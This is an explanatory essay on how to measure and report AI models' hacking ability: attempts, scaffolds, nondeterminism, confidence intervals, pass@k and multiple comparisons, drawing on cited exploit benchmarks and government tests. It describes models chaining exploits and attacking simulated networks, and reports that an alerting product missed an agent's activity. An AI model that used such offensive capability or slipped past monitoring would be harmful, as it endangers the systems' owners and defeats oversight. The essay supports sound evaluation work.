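# From demonstration to evidence: attempts, repeatability and reporting in tests of AI hacking ability

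## What a demonstration claims

Tests of AI hacking ability measure whether a language model, equipped with tools such as a command line, can find flaws in software and use them to get past its protections. AI developers test their own models, government institutes run tests as an outside check, and individual security researchers publish their own results. Some results come from a systematic trial, a planned series of attempts under fixed conditions in which every outcome counts. Others are demonstrations, published cases in which a model did something but no planned series of trials was run.

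Suppose a researcher sets up a test server with two flaws, one in a web application and one in the operating system. She points a model at the web application and asks for a file that only the server's administrator may read. The model uses the web flaw to run commands as an ordinary user, uses the operating-system flaw to gain the administrator's powers, and copies the file. She publishes an account saying that the model can chain exploits to take over a server. When a reader asks how often it worked, she replies that it worked in one of four attempts.

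### The vocabulary of the case

An exploit is input or code that uses a software flaw to do something the software should forbid. The model wrote two exploits and ran them in sequence, and the first made the second possible. This is called an exploit chain. A proof of concept is code showing that a flaw exists or that someone can trigger it, and it may fall well short of a working exploit. If the model had only crashed the web application, it would have had a proof of concept but no access to anything.

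Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), a post for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that a proof of concept shows only that a bug is reachable or reproducible. They report results on *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley that uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Every model tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress in building the parts of an exploit out of them.

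An attempt, or run, is one start-to-finish try by a model at a task, from a fresh state and within a stated budget. The researcher's "four attempts" could mean several things. If she let the model carry on after each failure with its notes intact, it made one long attempt. If she rewrote the prompt each time, it made four attempts, each under different conditions, and the last benefited from what she had learned from the others.

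The model also had help from the software around it, called the scaffold. A language model produces text, and the scaffold gives it tools, memory and instructions, turns its text into commands and feeds the results back. Elicitation is the work of prompting, equipping and tuning this set-up so that the model shows what it can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is a claim about one testing configuration. The transcript, which is the full record of a run's prompts, model outputs, commands and results, lets an outsider see whether the model found the second flaw or the researcher's prompt gave it away.

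### Five claims in one report

Readers of her account may conclude that the model succeeded once, that it succeeds at a certain rate, that it succeeds without expert help, that it does better than another model, or that it could succeed against defended systems in use. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and she has offered evidence only for the first.

The claim that an AI system completed a hacking task once requires one success and a sound verifier, which is the procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The transcript and the finished exploit should be available to anyone who doubts the claim. The number of earlier failures doesn't affect whether the success happened.

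**The model succeeds at a certain rate.** The success rate is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts made under the stated conditions. One success in four attempts is a rate of 25%, but four attempts are too few to predict the results of the next hundred with much confidence. A rate claim needs a systematic trial and a confidence interval, which is a range computed so that, over many repetitions of the study, it contains the true rate a stated share of the time. The claim must also specify the model, scaffold, budget and target, because the rate applies to that combination. Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic describe their earlier tests, in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview model searched for unknown flaws and wrote exploits for them, as useful for showcasing ability, but say they would ideally have had precise quantitative benchmarks.

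**It does it without expert help.** The evidence for this claim is a record of everything people contributed before, during and after the run. The researcher in the invented case chose the target, knew that it had two flaws and told the model which file to fetch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same problem when it tested several models on a staging copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* compares three methods: asking a model to review source code, letting it probe the running system as an autonomous agent, and having a security researcher steer it and approve each action. The code review took the least effort to start but the most human time overall, because experienced engineers had to check its reports, and many of the reported flaws were less serious than the model had rated them or not exploitable at all.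 A transcript showing no human intervention would have left out that work. The autonomous agent is the better evidence of independence. Like the steered model, it found a five-step route to other users' data, but AISI's staff had built its set-up and chosen its starting point.

**It does it better than another model.** A test of one model, like the researcher's, is no evidence for this. A comparison needs the same tasks, the same budgets, enough attempts on each side and elicitation of similar quality, and the last condition is hard to meet. For its main comparison, ExploitBench ran every model in an identical scaffold, with three trials and a limit of 300 turns. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) instead paired each model with its recommended scaffold. Its benchmark has 898 tasks drawn from real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of that operating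 system). Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, each with one attempt of up to two hours per task.

Those totals support a comparison between two model-and-scaffold pairs. They do not show that Mythos Preview is better at everything, since GPT-5.5 led on kernel tasks by 22 to 12. Cheng and colleagues describe the prompts as identical for all models, whereas Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview received an additional instruction file. The file may have made little difference, but a claim of superiority depends on such details. Even identical instructions would not settle which model is better. The ExploitGym paper acknowledges that one shared set may suit one model more than another.

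**The model could do this against defended systems in use.** This claim needs tests with ordinary protections switched on, and preferably with people or software watching for intruders. ExploitGym's main results come from targets with standard defences off. When the team turned the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 107 to 25 on ordinary programs, from 38 to 17 on V8 and from 12 to 3 on the kernel. Some of that fall may be luck, since a second attempt can fail with nothing changed, but luck probably doesn't explain most of it. The remaining successes show that the defences did not stop every attack.

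Those defences were passive. AISI says its simulated networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that setting off alerts carries no penalty for the model. It therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. Its cloud exercise came closer to real conditions, because the staging copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting product flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials. This is useful evidence about one organisation's defences against an attacker who starts with a researcher's access.

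### Why success and failure weigh differently

One verified success refutes the statement "this model cannot do it", even if other attempts fail. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a completed task as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, meaning the model can do at least that much. A failed test does not set an upper bound, because a different prompt, scaffold or round of training might have led to a success. Barnett and Thiergart also caution that nobody knows how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

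Suppose the researcher's transcripts show how three attempts failed. In one, the model decided that the second flaw was unusable and gave up; a better prompt might have helped. In another, it had the first exploit working but ran out of time, so it might have succeeded with more time. In the third, it guessed wrongly about the server's software and never recovered, which may have been bad luck.

Models fail in real tests for several reasons. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently stopped early because they judged the flaw impossible to exploit. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, which is evidence about its training but not its skill. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks. Some of the flaws may not be exploitable by anyone, in which case failure is the right result.

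Budget can have a large effect on results. In AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so a tester with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security firm Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. But more time does not always help. When the ExploitGym team extended the limit to six hours, Mythos Preview kept adding successes well past the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 stalled at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes.

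Barnett and Thiergart give an older example of the scaffold's effect. GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of the memory-overflow flaws in a benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

No tester can rule out a better set-up. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes elicitation as a search for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with comparable effort, and says the search has no clear stopping point because there will always be some way to improve the result. A hundred failures with a generous budget and a good scaffold are still strong evidence that the success rate is low under those conditions, though they don't show what it would be under others.

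Some of the disagreement over demonstrations comes from different meanings of "can". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. By that standard, one success in four attempts does not show that the model can take over the server, though it does disprove the claim that it never could. The paper also distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion), so a failed attempt does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability. Which sense of "can" matters depends on the attacker, who needs reliability if the first failure will raise the alarm but only one success if they can try again tomorrow.

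### Why the same model acts differently on each run

The researcher's four attempts may have produced four different runs even if she changed nothing between them. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software running it normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

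Even at temperature 0, a model usually does not give the same answer every time it receives the same request. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch alters the order of the arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies changes in batch size, caused by varying load on the server, as the main reason identical requests get different answers. The lab sent one model the same question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers matched, though the model ran more slowly. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism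 in LLM Inference* also lists the number and version of the graphics processors as causes. A researcher who rents a model over the internet cannot control any of these causes.

In a short answer, the difference between two runs may be a change of wording. In a hacking task, the model's text becomes a command and the command's output goes back to the model, so a small difference grows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces one such split between two runs of the same model on a software repair task at temperature 0. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one searched for a piece of code in a particular file and the other searched a whole directory. The run with the narrower search patched the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded. The task was ordinary programming, but a model attacking a test server works through the same loop of command and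 response. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering agents averaged between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs.

The target can also vary. As a defence, many systems place a program's memory at unpredictable addresses, so an exploit that depends on guessing an address may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

### Replay and rerun

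The researcher could try to reproduce the result in two ways. In a replay, she resets the server and runs the finished exploit chain again to see whether it still works, without involving a model. In a rerun, she starts the model afresh to see whether it produces a working chain again.

If she replayed her chain 50 times and it worked every time, she would have good evidence that the chain is real and stable, but she would learn nothing about how often the model produces one. Conversely, a model might write a working chain on every rerun, but each chain might fail on half its replays because it relies on a lucky guess about memory.

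ExploitBench's checks for its harder stages include replaying the exploit across several randomised memory layouts, so an exploit with a hard-coded address will not pass. Cheng and colleagues stress stability because a real attacker may get only one try. They report that Mythos Preview wrote a nearly deterministic exploit for a V8 flaw, where the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. This result shows how reliably the finished exploit works when replayed, but measuring how often the model would write one that stable requires rerunning the model from the start.

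If a server has the two flaws that the researcher's chain exploits, its owner should care mostly about whether the chain works when replayed, since anyone with a copy of a stable chain can use it. That chain is useless against a server with different flaws, so how often the model succeeds when the test is rerun is a better, though imperfect, guide to the risk for that server's owner.

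## What a given number of attempts can show

The researcher's model took over the test server in one of four attempts, so her best estimate of its success rate is 25%. But a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding exactly once in four attempts, and a model that succeeds 60% of the time has a 15% chance, so four attempts aren't enough to tell these models apart. She can still work out which success rates are hard to reconcile with her result, which depends on how many attempts she made and how she made them.

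### The binomial model

The usual starting point is to treat each attempt as the toss of a biased coin that lands on "success" with a fixed but unknown probability p, the true rate. The probability of exactly k successes in n attempts is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts succeed. Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. With a true rate of 25%, four attempts give no success 32% of the time, one success 42% of the time, two successes 21% of the time and more than two 5% of the time. Nearly a third of researchers who tried such a model four times would see it fail every time.

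The formula holds only if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. They are not independent if the model can read notes left over from an earlier attempt, or if an earlier attempt damaged the target. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) gives the example of EternalBlue, a well-known Windows exploit that can crash the machine it attacks and so spoil later attempts. *HAVE* (Sammartino and Pasquini, 2026) describes a system that measures how often known exploits work on a particular machine, restoring a saved snapshot of the machine before each trial. That system replays existing exploits, but repeated attempts by an AI model need the same reset, and the model's memory must also be cleared.

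The true rate also has to stay constant, so neither the prompt nor the model can change between attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for two checkpoints (saved versions) of Mythos Preview run against the same simulated corporate network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Combining these as 9 of 20 would give a success rate that describes neither checkpoint.

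Finally, the researcher has to count every attempt. If she had really made ten attempts and dismissed six failures as warm-ups, her result would be 1 of 10, which points to a much lower rate than 1 of 4. She may leave out an attempt if she does so under a rule that she wrote beforehand and that has nothing to do with the outcome, such as a rule excluding attempts interrupted by a power cut. A rule excluding attempts in which the model "got confused" would not qualify, because it removes only failures.

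### Turning a count into an interval

The formula that most people learn first for a confidence interval is the normal approximation,

p̂ ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It works well for large samples with middling rates. For small samples it has two faults. It puts a symmetrical bell curve around the observed rate, but when the true rate is near 0 or 1 the possible counts pile up against the limit and their distribution is lopsided. It also estimates the spread of the results from the observed rate itself. One success in one attempt gives an estimated spread of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if a single success proved that the model never fails.

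Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulation to measure how often different kinds of interval contain the true rate. They picked true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated test results from them. Even with 100 results per test, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found a far larger shortfall in a simulation based on tests of AI agents that operate phone apps. With three runs per task, the intervals contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The agents mostly either failed a given task every time or solved it every time, so three runs usually gave 0 of 3 or 3 of 3, and the interval had zero width.

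The Wilson interval repairs this with a small change. As *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) explains, it computes the spread at the hypothesised rate instead of the observed one. For each candidate rate p, the calculation checks whether the observed rate lies within z standard deviations of p, using the standard deviation that p would produce:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n )

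Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The Wilson interval always stays between 0 and 100% and always has some width. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a robotics paper with ten trials per method, lists the interval for every possible number of successes out of ten. It runs from 0 to 28% for 0 successes and from 72% to 100% for 10.

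Clopper and Pearson's exact interval uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower end is the success rate p at which the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one is 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which the chance of a result no better is 2.5%. For one success in four attempts, the lower end is 0.6%, where the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)⁴, equals 2.5%. The upper end is 81%, where the chance of at most one success, (1 − p)⁴ + 4p(1 − p)³, equals 2.5%. Software finds the same numbers from the beta distribution. For k successes in n attempts, *AgentAssay* (2026) gives the lower end as the 2.5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, and the upper end as the 97.5% quantile of one with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

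| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% | 21% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.6% to 81% | 5% to 70% | −17% to 67% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21% to 40% | 22% to 40% | 21% to 39% |

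A single success in a single attempt makes only true success rates below 2.5% implausible. The researcher's 1 success in 4 attempts excludes very little more, since her model's true rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 80%. At an observed success rate of 30%, going from 10 attempts to 100 narrows the exact confidence interval from 58 percentage points to 19. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes about four times as many.

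For claims that rest on one or four attempts, the exact interval seems safer than the Wilson interval, because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. With very few attempts, the Wilson interval can fall well short of 95% for particular true rates. If a model's true rate is 20%, a single attempt succeeds one time in five, and each time it does, the Wilson interval starts at 21% and excludes the true rate, so it contains the true rate only 80% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval over the exact one, which they consider needlessly wide, and they have a good case when the aim is accuracy on average. By 100 attempts, the choice hardly matters.

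To say there is a 95% probability that this model's rate lies in a given range, we need a prior, which is an assumption about how likely each rate was before the test. The exact interval of 0.6% to 81% doesn't use a prior, so it can't be read that way. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian calculation that Bowyer and colleagues recommend gives a 95% probability that the model's rate is between 5% and 72%. Someone who started out convinced that models can't do this would get a lower range.

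Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers on language models that carry out attacks and found a median of five test runs per model. The largest number in their table of experiment designs was ten. Five failures in five attempts at a task give an exact interval of 0 to 52% for the true success rate, and five successes give 48% to 100%. These intervals overlap slightly, so a model that always failed and a model that always succeeded could both have a true rate of 50%, though both results would then have been very unlikely.

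### When every attempt fails

A run of failures has its own shortcut, the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so if all n attempts fail, the upper limit on the true success rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n.

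For 0 of 10, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, which is a little rough because there are so few attempts; solving the equation exactly gives 26%. For 0 of 100, the rule gives 3% and the exact solution is 2.95%. These limits are one-sided, with the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, because the rate can't fall below zero. A two-sided exact interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper limit is higher, at 31% for 0 of 10 and 3.6% for 0 of 100.

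Ten straight failures are weak evidence of safety. A model that would take over a server in one attempt out of five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 straight failures.

### Comparing two models

In AISI's tests on the simulated network, the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models had the same true success rate. In that case, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall on any nine of the 20 attempts, and there are 167,960 ways to choose nine. Mythos Preview gets six or more of the successes in 31,060 of these, or 18.5%. Including gaps at least as large in GPT-5.5's favour doubles the probability to 37%.

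This is the test's two-sided p-value. Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. With a p-value of 0.37, the gap could easily be luck, but the models may still differ. Combining the two Wilson intervals using the statistician Robert Newcombe's method gives a 95% interval for the difference, from 12 points in GPT-5.5's favour to 60 points in Mythos Preview's.

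Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test tends to be too cautious with small samples, and they prefer to compute the probability that one model is better. Assuming every success rate was equally likely for each model before the test, the probability that Mythos Preview is better is about 90%. Someone who has to choose between the models should pick Mythos Preview, but ten attempts each are too few to claim that it is better at this attack.

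The comparison was designed with too few attempts to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, Fisher's test at the 5% level, with ten attempts per model, would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. If the weaker model succeeded three times, the stronger one would need nine successes for the difference to be statistically significant.

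The standard formula for the number of attempts per model is

n = ( 1.96 √( 2p̄(1 − p̄) ) + 0.84 √( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) )² / ( p₁ − p₂ )²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p̄ is their average, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For 30% against 60%, the top comes to about 3.78 and the bottom to 0.09, so each model needs 42 attempts. Fisher's test, being more cautious, needs about 49. Smaller differences cost far more, because the gap enters as a square: telling 30% from 40% takes about 356 attempts per model. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated networks, so even the 42 attempts per model could use 8.4 billion tokens between them.

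Some testers respond by reporting the size of the difference alongside the p-value. In the blog post *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2*, the security company Ethiack compares its own AI agent, Hackian, with others at penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Ethiack correctly points out that a non-significant p-value may only reflect a shortage of data, so it also reports Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs. It treats values above 1 as relevant even when the p-value is above 5%.

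With three runs per set-up, reporting Cohen's d alongside a p-value adds less than it seems to, because d is then the test statistic behind the p-value multiplied by a constant. A large d therefore doesn't independently confirm a difference. If two agents were equally good and their scores followed bell curves with the same spread, d would still exceed 1 in one direction or the other about 29% of the time. Effect sizes are worth reporting, but they need intervals too.

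### Many attempts at one task or one attempt at many

The researcher attacked one server four times, whereas Wang and colleagues used one attempt per task in ExploitGym. D'Oro and colleagues distinguish how reliably an agent solves a particular problem from how well it copes across different problems. Repeated attempts at one task measure only the first. A thousand attempts at the researcher's server would measure her model's success rate on that server very precisely, but would not show how it would do on the next one.

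One attempt at each of many tasks has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show how reliably a model can solve any one of them. Mythos Preview solved 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 17%. It might solve those 157 every time and the rest never, or it might have about a one-in-six chance on every task, and the total would look the same. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker with a particular target, but only repeat attempts at the same tasks can reveal it.

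*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 50. Every repeat of the benchmark will give exactly 50%, so there is no uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, and the binomial interval of 40% to 60% is much too wide for it. That interval is about right for generalised accuracy if the 100 tasks are a fair sample of the wider population, because the model might be able to solve 45 or 55 of another 100 tasks. NIST also found in real results that intervals from the simple average were too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalised accuracy.

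NIST also splits the variation in results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In one of its examples, a set of models averaged about 83% on two kinds of reasoning puzzle, one about simple tables and one about logical validity. On the table puzzles, the models were more consistent on each question, but their results varied more from question to question. Extra attempts per question would therefore reduce the uncertainty less for the table puzzles, where more of it comes from the choice of questions.

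### Attempts grouped by task

Many trials mix the two designs, with several attempts at each of several tasks. The binomial intervals above are then too narrow for conclusions about tasks in general. Suppose the 30 successes in 100 attempts came from ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model solved three tasks every time and the other seven never. The nine extra attempts at each task add no information about other tasks. The result is effectively 3 successes in 10, with an interval of 7% to 65% rather than 21% to 40%.

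Real cases usually fall between this extreme and full independence. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative. With ten attempts per task and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 100 attempts are worth about 18. The Wilson interval around 30% then runs from roughly 14% to 53%.

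*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the formula against real models' results on problems that share a source. One set contained school mathematics problems, with many variants generated from each template. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score between draws of problems was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the grouping were about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates the 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu then multiplied the intervals' width by the square root of the design effect, estimating ρ from a separate set of questions, and coverage on the grouped designs returned to between 93% and 98%.

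ρ varies a lot between datasets. It was about 0.74 in Qiu's mathematics data but typically 0.034 in a benchmark of software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. In that benchmark, drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Software repair looks more like exploit writing than school mathematics does, but that similarity is weak evidence that ρ is small for exploit writing, especially for repeated attempts at the same task.

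The bootstrap accounts for grouping without a formula. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time to show how much it varies. The resulting interval depends on what is resampled. When D'Oro and colleagues resampled only the individual runs, their 95% intervals for a whole test suite contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the variations in each task's set-up as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the tasks too raised it to 95%. AISI also resamples tasks and runs to get the error bands for its suite of narrow cyber tasks.

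Resampling cannot make up for a shortage of tasks. When Qiu bootstrapped over repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. AISI's suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample of long tasks could include harder or easier ones and move its estimates either way. A tester who can run 100 attempts and wants to know how a model performs on hacking tasks in general will usually learn more from 50 tasks tried twice than from five tasks tried 20 times.

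### Stopping at the first success

Suppose the researcher planned to stop at the model's first success, which came on the fourth attempt. Her result is still 1 of 4, but she didn't fix the number of attempts in advance. Her last attempt was bound to be a success, and a lucky early success would have ended the test before later failures could offset it. If a model's true success rate is 10% and many researchers each test it until the first success, the rates they report will average 26%.

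A correct interval has to account for the stopping rule she used. The lower end stays at 0.6%. The upper end falls from 81% to 71%, the success rate at which the first success would take four or more attempts only 2.5% of the time, or (1 − p)³ = 0.025. The Bayesian range of 5% to 72% is the same under either plan, because the probability of the observed sequence depends on p in the same way. None of these corrections helps a reader who hears about the success but not the three failures.

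A comparison of two models can mislead if the tester decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose a tester runs a few attempts on each model, checks the p-value, runs a few more if it is above 5%, and stops when it drops below. Each check is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. With five evenly spaced checks on a large sample, the chance of reporting a difference between two equal models rises from 5% to about 14%. The tester can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts in advance, or by setting a stricter threshold for each check before starting.

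### Testing many models

Luck can also inflate results when a tester tries many models and reports only the best. If 20 models each have a true success rate of 30% on a task and each gets ten attempts, any one of them has about a 5% chance of six or more successes, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is 62%. Reporting that model alone would make its success rate look at least twice as high as it is. Trying 20 prompts or 20 scaffolds on one model has the same effect.

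The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Ethiack's blog post lists 18 p-values, from six comparisons on three measures each, and mentions no correction. Ten are below 5%, but only one is below the corrected threshold of about 0.3%. The correction is strict here because the three measures overlap, and chance alone would produce only about one result below 5% in 18 tests, so some of the differences are probably real. But Ethiack describes the table as a selection of examples from its experiments, so it may have run more than 18 tests, and readers cannot correct for the ones it left out.

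A tester can avoid most of this by naming the main comparison before the first attempt and treating any other finding as something to test further. The best way to check a surprising winner is to run a new set of attempts. If the best of the 20 identical models got six successes by luck, it has only a 5% chance of getting six or more in its next ten attempts.

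## Retries, budgets and the cost of a success

If a model takes over a server in 1% of its attempts, an attacker who can run it a thousand times unnoticed should expect about ten successes, even though the rate looks weak in a table. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes the conditions that make low rates dangerous: the attacker has many possible targets, a failed attempt leaves the way in open, failure has few consequences, and defenders struggle to tell attacks from harmless traffic. Attackers can often make their failed attempts in private, too. If the target runs software anyone can download, the attacker can set up a copy, run the model against it until an exploit works, and only then approach the real target.

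### At least one success

If each independent attempt has a success rate of p, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a success rate of 8% has a 57% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, because 0.92¹⁰ is about 0.43. At a success rate of 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance. For any small success rate p, 1/p attempts give a chance of about 63%, and 3/p attempts give about 95%.

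A tester doesn't know p, and putting the observed rate into the formula gives a biased answer, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The curve flattens as p rises, so a lucky test raises the estimate by less than an equally unlucky one lowers it, and the estimates are too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, count c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain at least one success. There are C(n, k) such groups, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only failures, so the estimate is

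1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The researcher with one success in four attempts has six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain only failures. She therefore estimates pass@2 at 50%. Using the observed 25% success rate for each of two independent attempts would give 44%.

The estimator needs many more attempts than k. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. When k equals n, the number of attempts made, the estimate can only be 0 or 100%. The researcher's estimated pass@4 is 100%, though her next four attempts could easily all fail. Her interval of 0.6% to 81% for the success rate gives a range of 6% to nearly 100% for pass@10.

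The best settings also depend on k. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature makes the outputs more varied and only one has to be right. A tester who tunes a model for single attempts may therefore underestimate what it can do in a hundred.

### When the attacker gets one try

A state-backed group attacking a closely monitored system may lose access after one failure. If its chance of success on a single try is p, its chance of succeeding k times in a row is pᵏ. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten straight successes. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need a success rate of 99.5%.

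If a model succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimated chance that k attempts all succeed is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of k-attempt groups that contain only successes. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed AISI's simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Its estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is therefore 97%, and its estimated chance of three successes in three is 17%. Reporting only one of these figures can make the model look either almost certain to succeed or quite unreliable.

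Many real attacks combine the two cases. The attacker can retry while developing an exploit on a private copy of the target, where pass@k applies, but may get only one chance to use it against the real one. Success then depends on how reliably the finished exploit works when replayed. A company's internal network is harder to copy than a web browser, so an attacker there can practise less.

### Shared blind spots and unequal tasks

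Suppose a model takes over 8 of 100 servers when it gets one attempt at each. If it has an 8% chance on every server, it would take over about 57 of them with ten attempts at each. If it always succeeds on the same eight and always fails on the rest, it would still take over only eight. The formula 1 − (1 − 0.08)^10 gives about 57% in both cases. Retries won't help if a model wrongly judges a flaw to be unexploitable on every attempt, as some models may have done in ExploitGym.

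Most sets of tasks fall somewhere between these extremes. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of three problems. The chances of solving each problem in a single attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set (53% on average) and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second (13% on average). With 20 attempts per problem, the expected share solved is 67% for the first set but 84% for the second, because the first contains a problem that is nearly impossible. Putting the first set's average of 53% into the formula would give more than 99.9%. To avoid this error, testers should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

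*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises the cruder mistake of counting the test cases that a single program has to pass as separate attempts. The equivalent in hacking tests would be to replay one exploit ten times and report ten attempts by the model.

### Finding the output that works

Retrying is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early code-writing model, on 164 programming problems. It solved 37.7% of them with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one program passed the tests for 77.5%. But when the researchers picked one of the 100 programs without running the tests, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token according to the model, they solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from retrying depended on having the tests.

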